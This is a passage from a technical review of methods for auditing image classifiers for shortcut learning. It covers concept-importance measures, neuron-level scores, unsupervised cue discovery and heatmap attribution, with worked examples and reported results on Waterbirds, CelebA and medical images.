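The shortcut also had a large effect on accuracy for melanoma. The 90% network's balanced accuracy was 7.0 percentage points higher on test images with the lens than on clean ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the nine classes, and only the melanoma images differ between the two test sets, so accuracy on melanoma was about 63 points higher with the lens.

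Next, they tested for false positives with the network that had never seen the lens. They increased the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% at every correlation, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. The CAV scores stayed high and fluctuated without a clear trend.

A similar test added a timestamp that was absent from the networks' training data and often appeared together with the lens. ICON's result for the timestamp again stayed below 1%. One version of the CAV method gave it about 9%, and another version's results varied between 0.5% and 11%.

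These results don't show whether ICON would find a real shortcut when cue and label are closely correlated in the audit set. The test with the ten networks used a correlation of 0.30, and the tests at higher correlations covered only artefacts that the networks had not learned. Giving shared variance to the stronger variable leads to the right answer in those tests, but could lead to the wrong one when the shortcut is real.

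Comparing layers is more informative about the encoder. The lens had a clear share in the early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network, as expected of a visible object. In the clean network, that share had disappeared by the fourth layer before the output, but in the 40% network it stayed large through to the logits. An auditor who looked only at an early layer could mistake the clean network for one with a shortcut.

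Gerigk and colleagues found something similar in robots. They blocked the action tokens' access to the image at different layers and found that visual information pushed the tokens towards the shortcut in the early layers. The models differed in how far later layers corrected this.

The layers before the classifier head matter most for shortcut saturation. The 43% figure is for the logits, so it depends on the head as well as the encoder. An encoder that retains only a small trace of the lens could produce the same figure if the head gives that trace a large weight.

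### Errors and limits

Nobody knows the correct shares in real data, so Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on simulated images. They generated 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the image, and trained 90 networks. They scored each method by its total variation distance from the correct shares, which is the fraction of importance it assigns to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
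|---|---|---|
| Second to last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON did best in the hidden layers, but it still misplaced between a fifth and a third of the importance there, so an auditor shouldn't read much into a difference between, say, 12% and 15%. The test's ground truth is a share of variance, and the researchers acknowledge that this puts probes and CAVs at a disadvantage because their scores measure something else.

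In the simulation, as the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance the probe assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The importance ICON assigned to them hardly changed. ICON's error levelled off at around 250 audit images, which is useful in medicine, where labels for many concepts are expensive.

A more realistic example is a network that predicts people's age from brain scans. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status as the most important of 30 concepts, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired. ICON assigned almost no importance to employment status and about 77% to age. A separate statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the prediction after adjusting for age and seven other concepts. This supports ICON's result, although ICON and the test both adjust for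 age and could share some errors.

ICON assumes that the features encode concepts linearly. Suppose a box moves one feature up by 1 in half the images and down by 1 in the other half, depending on something that isn't in the concept set. The box has a strong effect on that feature, but its average effect is zero, so ICON gives it no share. The effect ends up in the unexplained share, together with the effects of every concept the auditor didn't think of.

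Rescaling the features in step 1 can also hide dominance. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 directions, the cue's direction held 99% of the variance. If each direction is a single feature, rescaling cuts the cue's share to 1%. To measure dominance, an auditor should therefore repeat the analysis on features that are centred but not rescaled.

### Cues in individual neurons

Le and colleagues measure how strongly single neurons in the last layer focus on a cue. For each neuron and image, they use Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap of the image and keep only the region above a threshold. The neuron's spurious score is the share of this region that overlaps with the cue, averaged over 50 training images. If the region covers 20 positions and 14 of them lie on a colour patch, the share for that image is 0.7.

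In a ResNet18 trained on the skin images, the scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.8. Neurons at either end consistently focused on the patch or on the lesion, while those in between switched between the two from image to image. In a vision transformer, the average score was 0.23, compared with 0.40 in the ResNet18, and the researchers found no clear set of neurons that focused on the patch.

Switching off the ResNet18 neurons with scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch by only three percentage points, from 37% to 40%. The average score isn't a reliable guide to the model's predictions either. One repair method raised worst-group accuracy to 71% and left the average score at 0.39, while another raised accuracy to 73% and lowered the score to 0.18.

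The score also needs a baseline, because a neuron that focuses on random parts of the image will overlap with a large cue more often than with a small one. The ResNet18's average was 0.45 on Waterbirds, where the cue is the whole background. If the background covers 70% of a typical image, random focus would give 0.7, so a score of 0.45 would mean that these neurons focus on the birds more than chance. On the skin images, the score of 0.40 would be four times chance if the patch covered 10% of the image.

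The score can fall as a shortcut saturates more of the representation. Le and colleagues note that a neuron can get a low score although it seems to respond to the edge of a patch, because its heatmap lies mostly outside the patch. A saturated region would have the same effect on a larger scale. If a box touches 4 positions and a neuron responds to it across 30, the score is 4/30, or 0.13, which counts as low. If the response stays within the box, the score is 1. The low average in the vision transformer could therefore mean either that its neurons respond less to the patch or that attention has spread the response over more of the image.

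## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

An auditor needs to know where the cue is in each image to calculate a neuron's spurious score, and needs a label for every concept to use ICON. A large unexplained share in ICON can be a sign that a concept is missing, but it doesn't identify the concept. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular shortcut first has to list candidates, using either the encoder's features or the data.

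Someone then has to decide which candidates are shortcuts, and the answer depends on the task. In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) give the example of Chinese characters, which are irrelevant to recognising an object but may be good evidence of where a photograph was taken.

### Concepts that mistakes have in common

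If a model uses both a cue and the core feature, its mistakes contain information about the cue. When a Waterbirds model labels a water bird as a land bird (a false negative for the class "water bird"), the bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably a water background. When the model labels a land bird as a water bird (a false positive), the background probably contains water.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use this pattern to rank concepts without knowing the cue. They need a finished classifier and an audit set with class labels, and they repeat these steps for each class:

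1. Collect the audit images that the model assigns to the class, and cut patches out of them.
2. Enlarge each patch, run it through the encoder, and use non-negative matrix factorisation to divide the activations into concepts, as CRAFT does.
3. Run each false negative and false positive through the encoder to get its activations *a*. Take one gradient step, *a*′ = *a* − *d*∇ℓ, where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and *d* is the step size. This changes the activations but not the model's weights. Set any negative values to 0.
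4. Express *a* and *a*′ as mixtures of the concepts, and count a concept as active if its amount is above 0.
5. Give each concept the score *S* = (*G* + *R*) / 2.

*G* is the share of false negatives where the step switches the concept on, minus the share where it switches the concept off. *R* is the share of false positives where the step switches the concept off, minus the share where it switches the concept on.

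For example, suppose the model has 40 false negatives and 25 false positives for "water bird". A sea concept is active on 4 of the false negatives before the step and 36 after it, so *G* is 32/40, or 0.8. It is active on 20 of the false positives before the step and 5 after it, so *R* is 15/25, or 0.6. The score is 0.7. A feather concept that was already active on most of the false negatives and few of the false positives would change much less, so it would score close to 0.

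Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a likely shortcut if it scores above 0.55. They chose this threshold on Waterbirds, where they could check the concepts against outlines of the birds. For concepts above the threshold, background made up on average more than 80% of the pixels in the patches that activated them most strongly. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't make this check and has to assume that the threshold carries over.

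### What the score measures

The score has a simpler interpretation when there are two classes and the head is linear. The gradient is then

∇ℓ = −(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂),

where *p* is the probability of the correct class, *w*₁ holds the head's weights for that class and *w*₂ holds its weights for the other. The step therefore moves every false negative in the same direction and every false positive in the opposite direction. Only the distance varies.

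Vitry and colleagues set *d* to 20,000, which probably makes the step much larger than the original activations. After such a step, a concept that the head strongly favours for the class will be active on nearly all the false negatives and almost none of the false positives. Its score is then roughly the average of the share of false negatives that originally lacked the concept and the share of false positives that originally had it. This fits their finding that larger steps made the score more reliable up to a point, after which the score stopped changing.

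By this approximation, a favoured concept scores 0.5 if it is equally common on both kinds of mistake. If it appears on 30% of each, the score is (0.7 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5. The threshold of 0.55 is only slightly higher, and a core feature can also exceed it, because a water bird whose own features are hard to see is more likely to be a false negative.

The results on Colored MNIST suggest that the method can raise false alarms. In models trained on digits whose colour was unrelated to the label, it still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts, depending on the audit set. None of the concepts in these models scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have avoided the false alarms, but it might also have missed real shortcuts.

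The method also needs mistakes that reveal the shortcut. If every healthy X-ray in the audit set has a black box and no other X-ray does, a model that relies on the box will make hardly any mistakes. The auditor has to add images that break this correlation, such as healthy X-rays without a box and pneumonia X-rays with one.

Even then, the method can find the box but can't show that it saturates the representation. The encoder processes each patch separately when the concepts are formed, so a box can't affect the activations of a patch that doesn't contain it.

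### Suppressing the flagged concepts

To test whether the model relies on the flagged concepts, Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from each test image's activations, rescaled the result to the activations' original length and passed it to the unchanged head. They repeated this with an equal number of randomly chosen concepts as a comparison. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The Colored MNIST row is for an audit set in which colour and label are linked in the same way as in the training data.

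| Dataset | Nothing suppressed | Flagged concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

On Waterbirds, suppressing an average of about four flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points. Suppressing random concepts instead reduced accuracy to 43.7%, so the improvement depends on which concepts are suppressed and doesn't come from a general effect of suppression, such as making the model less confident. Suppressing the flagged concepts also raised average accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%.

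The CelebA result is weaker because the random runs varied so much (45.4 ± 17.9) that the 8-point advantage of the flagged concepts could be due to chance.

On Colored MNIST, suppressing the flagged concepts reduced performance on the worst group, even though the concepts matched the colours well. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the colour concepts also contained information about the digits' shapes. The method can thus identify a cue correctly but fail to remove it cleanly. The method also never flagged a concept for the digit nine, whose usual colour was grey. The researchers suspect that the model treats grey as a default and barely encodes it.

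### Why gender is hard to isolate

On CelebA, the flagged concepts were only weakly related to the labelled cue, gender. Vitry and colleagues measured how well each concept's activity matched the cue with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The flagged concepts averaged 0.16 on CelebA, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. On Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, the flagged concepts averaged 0.39 and the others 0.15.

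This is probably because gender has no single location in a photograph. A patch 50 pixels wide may show lips, an eye with make-up or the ends of long hair, each of which is only weak evidence of gender. The factorisation therefore produces several concepts that are each partly related to gender.

A model can still combine weak signs of gender. Suppose there are nine independent signs, each present in 60% of the women and 40% of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, each sign has a correlation of only 0.2 with gender and identifies it correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote of all nine is correct 73% of the time. An auditor who checked the signs one by one could miss how much the model relies on gender.

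The patches can also be ambiguous. Those for one concept flagged for "blond" show long blond hair, so the concept could represent length, which is related to the gender shortcut, or colour, which is the core feature. Vitry and colleagues lean towards length.

### A subspace instead of separate concepts

A method that doesn't divide the activations into patch concepts could avoid this problem. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for a small set of directions in the features that images from different classes share. They project the features *v* of each image onto these directions:

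*s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*.

The columns of *A* are the directions, and *s* is the part of *v* that they can reproduce. Zheng and colleagues call *s* a prediction shortcut if the head classifies both a water bird and a land bird as "water bird" and still does so when given only *s*.

They learn *A* from held-out images, half with high loss and half with low loss in each class, and use only those on which the model is most confident. Training images worked poorly on Waterbirds because the model already classified most of them correctly. They then retrain the head so that it still classifies the images but does badly when given only *s*.

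However, their definition doesn't separate shortcuts from core features. In a task with two classes, let *A* contain only the direction *w*₁ − *w*₂. Projecting onto this direction leaves the difference between the two class scores unchanged, so every image keeps its prediction, whether the model relies on the background, the bird or both. The training objective doesn't rule out this solution.

The accuracy results also don't establish whether the method finds the real shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. DFR, a simpler method that also retrains the head on held-out images, used only class labels here.

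| Dataset | Original model | DFR | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| CelebA | 45.6 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| CheXpert | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

DFR achieves most of the improvement without looking for a shortcut. ShortcutProbe still helped on CheXpert when Zheng and colleagues replaced its learned directions with random ones. It may therefore be useful for repairing a head, but better accuracy after the repair is not evidence that *A* contains the cue.

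Naming what *A* contains is also difficult. The projection depends only on the subspace, so infinitely many other sets of directions would give the same *s*. An auditor can look at the images with the largest projections, but each column won't necessarily represent one cue.

### Clusters of images in a transformer

Kuhn and colleagues start by grouping similar images. They average each image's patch tokens in the last block of a vision transformer, reduce the averages to 50 principal components and use k-means to divide the held-out images into two clusters.

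Next, the method searches the 20 images closest to each cluster's centre for patches that distinguish the clusters. It compares the patches' keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide where to get information. For each cluster, it selects the 200 patches whose keys are furthest on average from those in the other cluster. A vision-language model describes these patches, and a language model summarises the descriptions.

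The summaries for skin lesions mention blue and yellow circles, which are the coloured patches. Those for knees mention letters and numbers from a hospital tag that the researchers had added mostly to X-rays of healthy knees. Those for cartons mention Chinese writing.

Kuhn and colleagues then deleted similar patches from the test images and retrained the last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 74.7% on the skin images, from 37.3% to 81.7% on the knee X-rays and from 69.0% to 87.0% on the carton images. The method was fairly selective on the skin images, deleting at least one patch from 89.6% of images with the cue and 5.0% of images without it.

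In a user study, 50 people picked the summary that most likely described a shortcut and were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. This result probably overestimates how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers had already checked that each language model's top three answers included the correct cue.

The auditor can also use a formula to choose the cluster. The formula favours clusters in which most images belong to one class and the model is confidently right about that class but confidently wrong about the other. But it always selects one of the two clusters, even if the model has no shortcut.

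Because the method divides the images into only two clusters, a cue stands out only if it is among the main differences between images. The method is therefore better suited to finding cues that dominate the representation than cues that are merely present in it. On CelebA, it found clothing colour, jewellery and neckties but not gender.

Kuhn and colleagues left Waterbirds out of their main tests because their transformer already had a worst-group accuracy above 90% on it. The vision transformer that Le and colleagues tested reached only 65%, so a transformer can still rely on the background shortcut.

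### Searching the dataset

Other methods look for cues that are linked to the label in the data, whether or not a particular model uses them. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. The researchers ranked these numbers by how well they separated the classes. They then varied one number at a time and showed the reconstructed images to a person, who judged whether the change was relevant to the task.

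In all six datasets they tested, the shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers. They found that photographs of good and bad lemons differed in zoom level, which they believe nobody had noticed before. They also identified gender as a shortcut in CelebA, probably because each number describes the whole image rather than a small patch. But a number can represent more than one property. In COVID X-rays, changing one number altered both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs.

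Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use a sparse autoencoder, which expands the features instead of compressing them. They start with the activations *z* of each image patch in CLIP. The autoencoder turns *z* into a list *f* with many times as many numbers, for example 16 or 32, and uses *f* to calculate a reconstruction *ẑ*. Training minimises

‖*z* − *ẑ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The second term penalizes active concepts. A concept with an activation of 2 adds 2λ to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 2λ. As a result, only a few concepts are active on each patch. GPT-4o then writes a short description of each concept from the images that activate it most.

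To separate core features from other concepts, ConceptScope makes two versions of an image, one with the concept's region hidden and one with everything else hidden. It uses CLIP to measure how well each version matches the class name. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle has a similarity of 0.30 with "sea turtle", which falls to 0.20 without the shell and to 0.27 with only the shell. The shell's alignment score for this image is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, which is 1.2. If hiding the beach gives 0.29 and showing only the beach gives 0.15, the beach scores 0.77.

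ConceptScope averages these ratios over the images of the class. It classifies concepts with unusually high averages as target concepts and the rest as context concepts. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the average for context concepts. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater, so "beach" is a natural candidate for a bias concept.

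This last rule has two weaknesses for shortcut detection. First, it compares different concepts within a class but not the same concept between classes. The dark margin of an X-ray could count as a bias concept for both healthy and ill patients, even though it doesn't predict the diagnosis. Second, it averages activation over the whole image, which favours large cues. On a grid of 256 patches, a black box with an activation of 1 on 4 patches averages 0.016, while a background with an activation of 0.1 on 200 patches averages 0.078. An auditor looking for small cues should take a concept's highest activation in each image and compare it between classes.

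In a test with known cues, Choi and colleagues took the ten images that most strongly activated each bias concept and counted how many contained the cue. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of them did, but two earlier methods did equally well. On NICO++, a collection of photographs with labelled settings, 73% to 74% of the images contained it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

These tests show that ConceptScope can find cues in the data, but not that a given model uses them. Choi and colleagues tested 34 ImageNet models and found some indirect evidence that models do. Among images with strong target concepts, the models were more accurate on those that also had strong bias concepts, but images without the usual surroundings may also be harder for other reasons.

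Another limitation is that CLIP may not represent a medical cue well. Choi and colleagues recommend training the autoencoder on images from the relevant field, possibly with a different encoder. Training it on the suspect encoder's activations would also show which concepts that encoder represents. The auditor would then need another way to separate core features from context, since an encoder trained only on X-rays can't compare images with class names.

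### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can split one cue across several concepts, each of which may be too weak to attract attention. It can also merge a cue with something that often appears alongside it, which may hide the cue inside a concept that looks legitimate.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well the concepts found by sparse autoencoders match human labels. They matched each labelled attribute, such as a striped belly, with up to three concepts. They also made pairs of images that differed in only one attribute and checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off as expected.

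They first tested their own measures on untrained autoencoders and random activations, and the scores dropped sharply in both cases. An established measure of whether each concept responds to similar images hardly changed. Another, of how well the autoencoder preserves the similarities between images, was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. High scores on these two established measures are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

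Larger autoencoders were not always better. In one common type trained on bird images, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edited images peaked with far fewer and then fell sharply. Another type had no such drop on the same images. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of concepts and tested at most 4,096. ConceptScope uses 16,384, which is 16 times the 1,024 activations per patch in CLIP's larger model. The results of Klotz and colleagues may not carry over directly, because they used one set of features per image and ConceptScope works on patches.

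On the bird images, all the autoencoders also matched the labels less well than a linear probe trained on the original features, so some information in the features was not available as individual concepts. An encoder may therefore represent a cue even if the autoencoder has no concept for it.

### Comparing class weights with words

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEE, which finds candidate shortcuts without needing any misclassified images. It requires an encoder that handles both images and text, such as CLIP. BEE sets each class's weights in a linear head to the text features of the class name, then trains the head on the frozen image features. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps predict the label.

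The auditor compares the trained weights with the text features of many candidate words, after removing words that describe the class itself. According to the research group bit-ml, the score for class *k* and concept *c* is

cos(*w*ₖ, *v*ᶜ) − maxⱼ≠ₖ cos(*w*ⱼ, *v*ᶜ),

where *v*ᶜ is the text feature of the concept. Suppose "firefighter" has a similarity of 0.35 with the weights for "fire engine" and at most 0.20 with those for any other class. Its score is 0.15. If "street" has a similarity of 0.30 with "fire engine" but 0.29 with "ambulance", its score is only 0.01. BEE sorts the scores and puts the cut-off where the curve bends most.

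This formula uses the final weights, not how they changed during training. "Firefighter" may have been close to "fire engine" from the start because the words have related meanings. An auditor can check this by calculating the same score with the initial weights. If that score is already 0.15, training on the images did not create the association.

The results suggest that BEE finds real cues. According to *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, it recovered the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA. The concepts it found in ImageNet also reduced the accuracy of models trained independently of CLIP, so they can't all be peculiar to CLIP's features.

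BEE can work even if every healthy X-ray has a box and no other X-ray does, because it doesn't need images that break this pattern. The auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular cue, but the text-compatible encoder has to represent the box, and the list of words has to include something like "black square".

### What each method needs

The methods that search the dataset or train a new head can suggest cues, but the auditor still has to check whether the suspect encoder represents them. In the table, "gradient step" is Vitry and colleagues' method and "image clusters" is Kuhn and colleagues'. All six methods use class labels at some stage, but none needs labels for the cue.

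| Method | Use of class labels | Needs mistakes? | Needs a text encoder? | Role of a human judge | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | Finding mistakes | Yes | No | Separates cues from core features | Encoder and head |
| ShortcutProbe | Sorting images by loss and retraining the head | Yes, or images with a high loss | No | Interprets the subspace | Encoder features that affect the head |
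| Image clusters | Choosing a cluster automatically and retraining the last layer | No, but they help the automatic choice | No, but it uses a vision-language model for descriptions | Chooses the cluster, unless a formula does | Encoder |
| Variational autoencoder | Ranking the numbers | No | No | Decides which changes are irrelevant | Dataset |
| ConceptScope | Comparing concepts within each class | No | Yes | Checks the automatic categories | Dataset, as CLIP represents it |
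| BEE | Training a new head | No | Yes | Checks the list of words | Dataset, through the new head |

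## How explanations of predictions differ

Heatmaps of single predictions are an older and more common way to look for shortcuts than any of these methods. Attribution methods make them by estimating how much each pixel, or each position in a feature map, contributes to a class score. NAVE groups positions by their activations and doesn't use the class score, so the two kinds of map can differ for the same X-ray.

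### Where the class score enters

Grad-CAM works on a feature map, usually the output of the last block. Let *A*ₖ(*p*) be the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, *N* the number of positions and *y* the score of the class that the auditor wants to explain. The method gives each channel a weight,

αₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*),

and uses the weights to calculate the heatmap:

*L*(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*p*)).

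The first formula uses the gradient of the class score. In a ResNet50, the head applies its weights *w* to the average of the last feature map, so αₖ is *w*ₖ/*N*. The heatmap then shows each position's contribution to the score, with negative contributions set to zero.

Suppose a black box in an image touches 4 positions of a 14 by 14 grid, but a "box" channel has a value of 1 at 30 positions. A "lung" channel has a value of 1 at 60 other positions. If the head's weights for "healthy" are 3 for the box channel and 1 for the lung channel, the channels contribute 90/196 and 60/196 to the score. Grad-CAM marks all 30 box positions three times as brightly as the lung positions. If retraining the head changes the weights to 0 and 1, the box disappears from the Grad-CAM heatmap, but the NAVE map stays the same because the activations have not changed.

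Integrated Gradients assigns credit to the input pixels. It compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x̄* and adds up the gradients along a straight path between them:

(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*y*(*x̄* + *t*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*.

The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline. A common baseline is an all-black image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) also uses it in most cases. It would be a poor choice for the X-rays with black boxes, because every pixel in the box equals its baseline. *x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ is then 0, and the box gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on it. If the auditor knows about the box, the same X-ray without it is a better baseline. The box's pixels then get all the credit, and their values add up to the change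 in the score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the heatmap divides the score among the pixels.

The explanation depends on the chosen class in all three methods. If the box raises the score for "healthy" and lowers the score for "pneumonia", Grad-CAM for "pneumonia" sets the box's negative contribution to zero, so the box doesn't show up in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend testing a suspected cue on images that contain it, using the class that the cue predicts.

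Explaining only one score can also cause a false alarm. If the head gives the box channel a weight of 3 for both classes, the box raises both scores equally and can't affect the prediction, yet Grad-CAM highlights it for either class. Explaining the difference between the two scores avoids this.

Some attribution methods do not depend strongly on the head. Adebayo and colleagues cite studies in which some methods that alter the backward pass were insensitive to the weights of the later layers. Guided backpropagation, a well-known method that alters the backward pass by discarding negative signals, might produce nearly the same heatmaps after the head is retrained.

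### Shortcuts that heatmaps have found

In the best-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to explain the predictions of a horse classifier from the PASCAL VOC benchmark. For many horse photographs, the relevance was on the copyright watermark instead of the horse.

They also automated part of the search by clustering the heatmaps of many images. If the images in one cluster all have high relevance in the same corner, an auditor can spot the pattern without suspecting a watermark beforehand. This works well when the cue is always in the same place. The black boxes in the X-rays appear at random positions, so their heatmaps may not be similar enough to form a cluster.

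Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, varied the strength of a shortcut and tracked how the heatmaps changed. They combined X-rays from two hospital systems and trained 11 models to detect pneumonia. Across the models, the share of pneumonia images that came from the first hospital system rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, while the share of other images that came from it fell from 100% to 0%.

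When the hospitals were balanced, the model classified 63.9% of a balanced test set correctly. At either extreme, accuracy on this test set was 50%, because it was close to 100% on images that matched the training pattern and close to 0% on images that reversed it. The models at the extremes had learned to recognise the hospital but had learned almost nothing about pneumonia.

The models were ProtoPNets, which classify an image by comparing its features with stored examples from the training images, called prototypes. Gautam and colleagues used a variant of LRP to trace each prototype's similarity score back to the pixels. In the models with a strong imbalance, the relevance lay on text annotations in the X-rays, and it moved towards the centre of the image as the imbalance fell. Some annotations were still visible in the relevance maps at a split of 60 to 40. At that split, predicting the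 label from the hospital alone is correct only 60% of the time, slightly less than the balanced model's accuracy, so a cue doesn't have to be the best predictor for a model to use it.

The accuracy results show that the models relied on differences between the hospitals, but only the heatmaps point to the text. Gautam and colleagues did not retest the models with the text removed. The scanners may also have differed in contrast or noise, which would not appear as a bright spot. Even in the balanced case, some prototypes responded to medical equipment such as chest tubes.

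### Comparing heatmaps across models

Auditors usually inspect heatmaps one image at a time. OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, instead compares the regions that three models use across a whole test set:

1. Take the suspect model, for example one that detects fluid around the lungs. Train a second model for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels. Train a third model to predict the attribute itself.
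2. Make a heatmap for every test image and model, and divide it into regions.
3. Rank the regions of each heatmap by their average relevance, and take the median rank of each region over all images.
4. Calculate how well the suspect model's ranking matches the attribute model's ranking after accounting for the balanced model.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Let *a* be the correlation between the suspect and attribute models, *b* the correlation between the suspect and balanced models, and *c* the correlation between the attribute and balanced models. The partial correlation is

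(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

If the suspect and attribute models each have a correlation of 0.8 with the balanced model (*b* = *c* = 0.8), a correlation of *a* = 0.64 between them gives a partial correlation of 0, because their similarity to the balanced model accounts for all of that correlation. If *a* is 0.82, the partial correlation is 0.5.

Achara and colleagues tested this on hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the most biased training sets for the first two, only 50 of 10,000 images were exceptions to the link between attribute and label. With a ResNet50, the partial correlations were at least 0.96 for CelebA and 0.90 for the X-rays. A three-dimensional version of the network reached 0.89 on the brain scans.

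As the researchers added images that broke the link, the correlations fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on CelebA. The researchers suggest that the cue is spread out in the X-rays but concentrated in a few parts of the face in CelebA.

A linear probe showed no comparable change in the ResNet50s. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the features of the most biased X-ray model and 0.909 from those of the balanced model. For CelebA, the AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.972. The ResNet50 features therefore encoded the attribute almost equally well whether or not the model relied on it. With InceptionV3, the AUROC for the X-rays fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758.

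The regions that OSCAR identified also helped to repair one model. Achara and colleagues reweighted the positions in the last feature map just before the network averages over them. This raised the CelebA ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly shuffled weights gave 21.1% on average. On the X-rays, the same repair raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% but lowered InceptionV3's from 34.6% to 33.4%. The repair can only work well if the shortcut and the core feature are in different places.

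OSCAR's significance test probably overstates the evidence, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. A standard ResNet50 has only 49 positions in its last block at this image size. The researchers enlarged the heatmaps by interpolation and divided them into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions share much of the same information.

The method also needs labels for the suspected attribute and images that are roughly aligned. It would work poorly for a box placed at random positions, because each region's median rank would hide a cue that appears there only occasionally. Two models can also rank the same region highly for different reasons, since attributes such as hair colour and hair length are in the same place.

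### When nobody knows what to look for

All these successes depended on someone recognising the cue, or at least suspecting the attribute. Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without that knowledge. In hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The researchers first checked whether each model relied on the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had not assigned to the class linked to it, added the cue, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of the images switched, and "normal" if less than 10% switched for every cue and class.

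Next, they measured how closely the heatmaps resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue, using the similarity measure SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for images with the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Knees, spurious | Knees, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
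| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps often marked the tag in models that relied on it, but the normal models' heatmaps scored almost as high. For the dogs, the plain gradient even scored higher in the normal model. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it.

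To simulate an unknown cue, the researchers compared the two models' heatmaps on images without the cue. They conclude that the methods did not reveal the tag or the stripes. However, the similarity for the tag models was only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. Their rule of thumb treats scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ considerably. The usefulness of this difference as a warning depends on how similar the heatmaps of two normal models would be, and an auditor with only one model cannot make the comparison.

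The user study is more direct evidence. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among people who did not know about the possible cues, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was also 3 among people who had been told about the cues. Only participants who knew about the cues and saw scores for named concepts rejected the model, with a median of 2.

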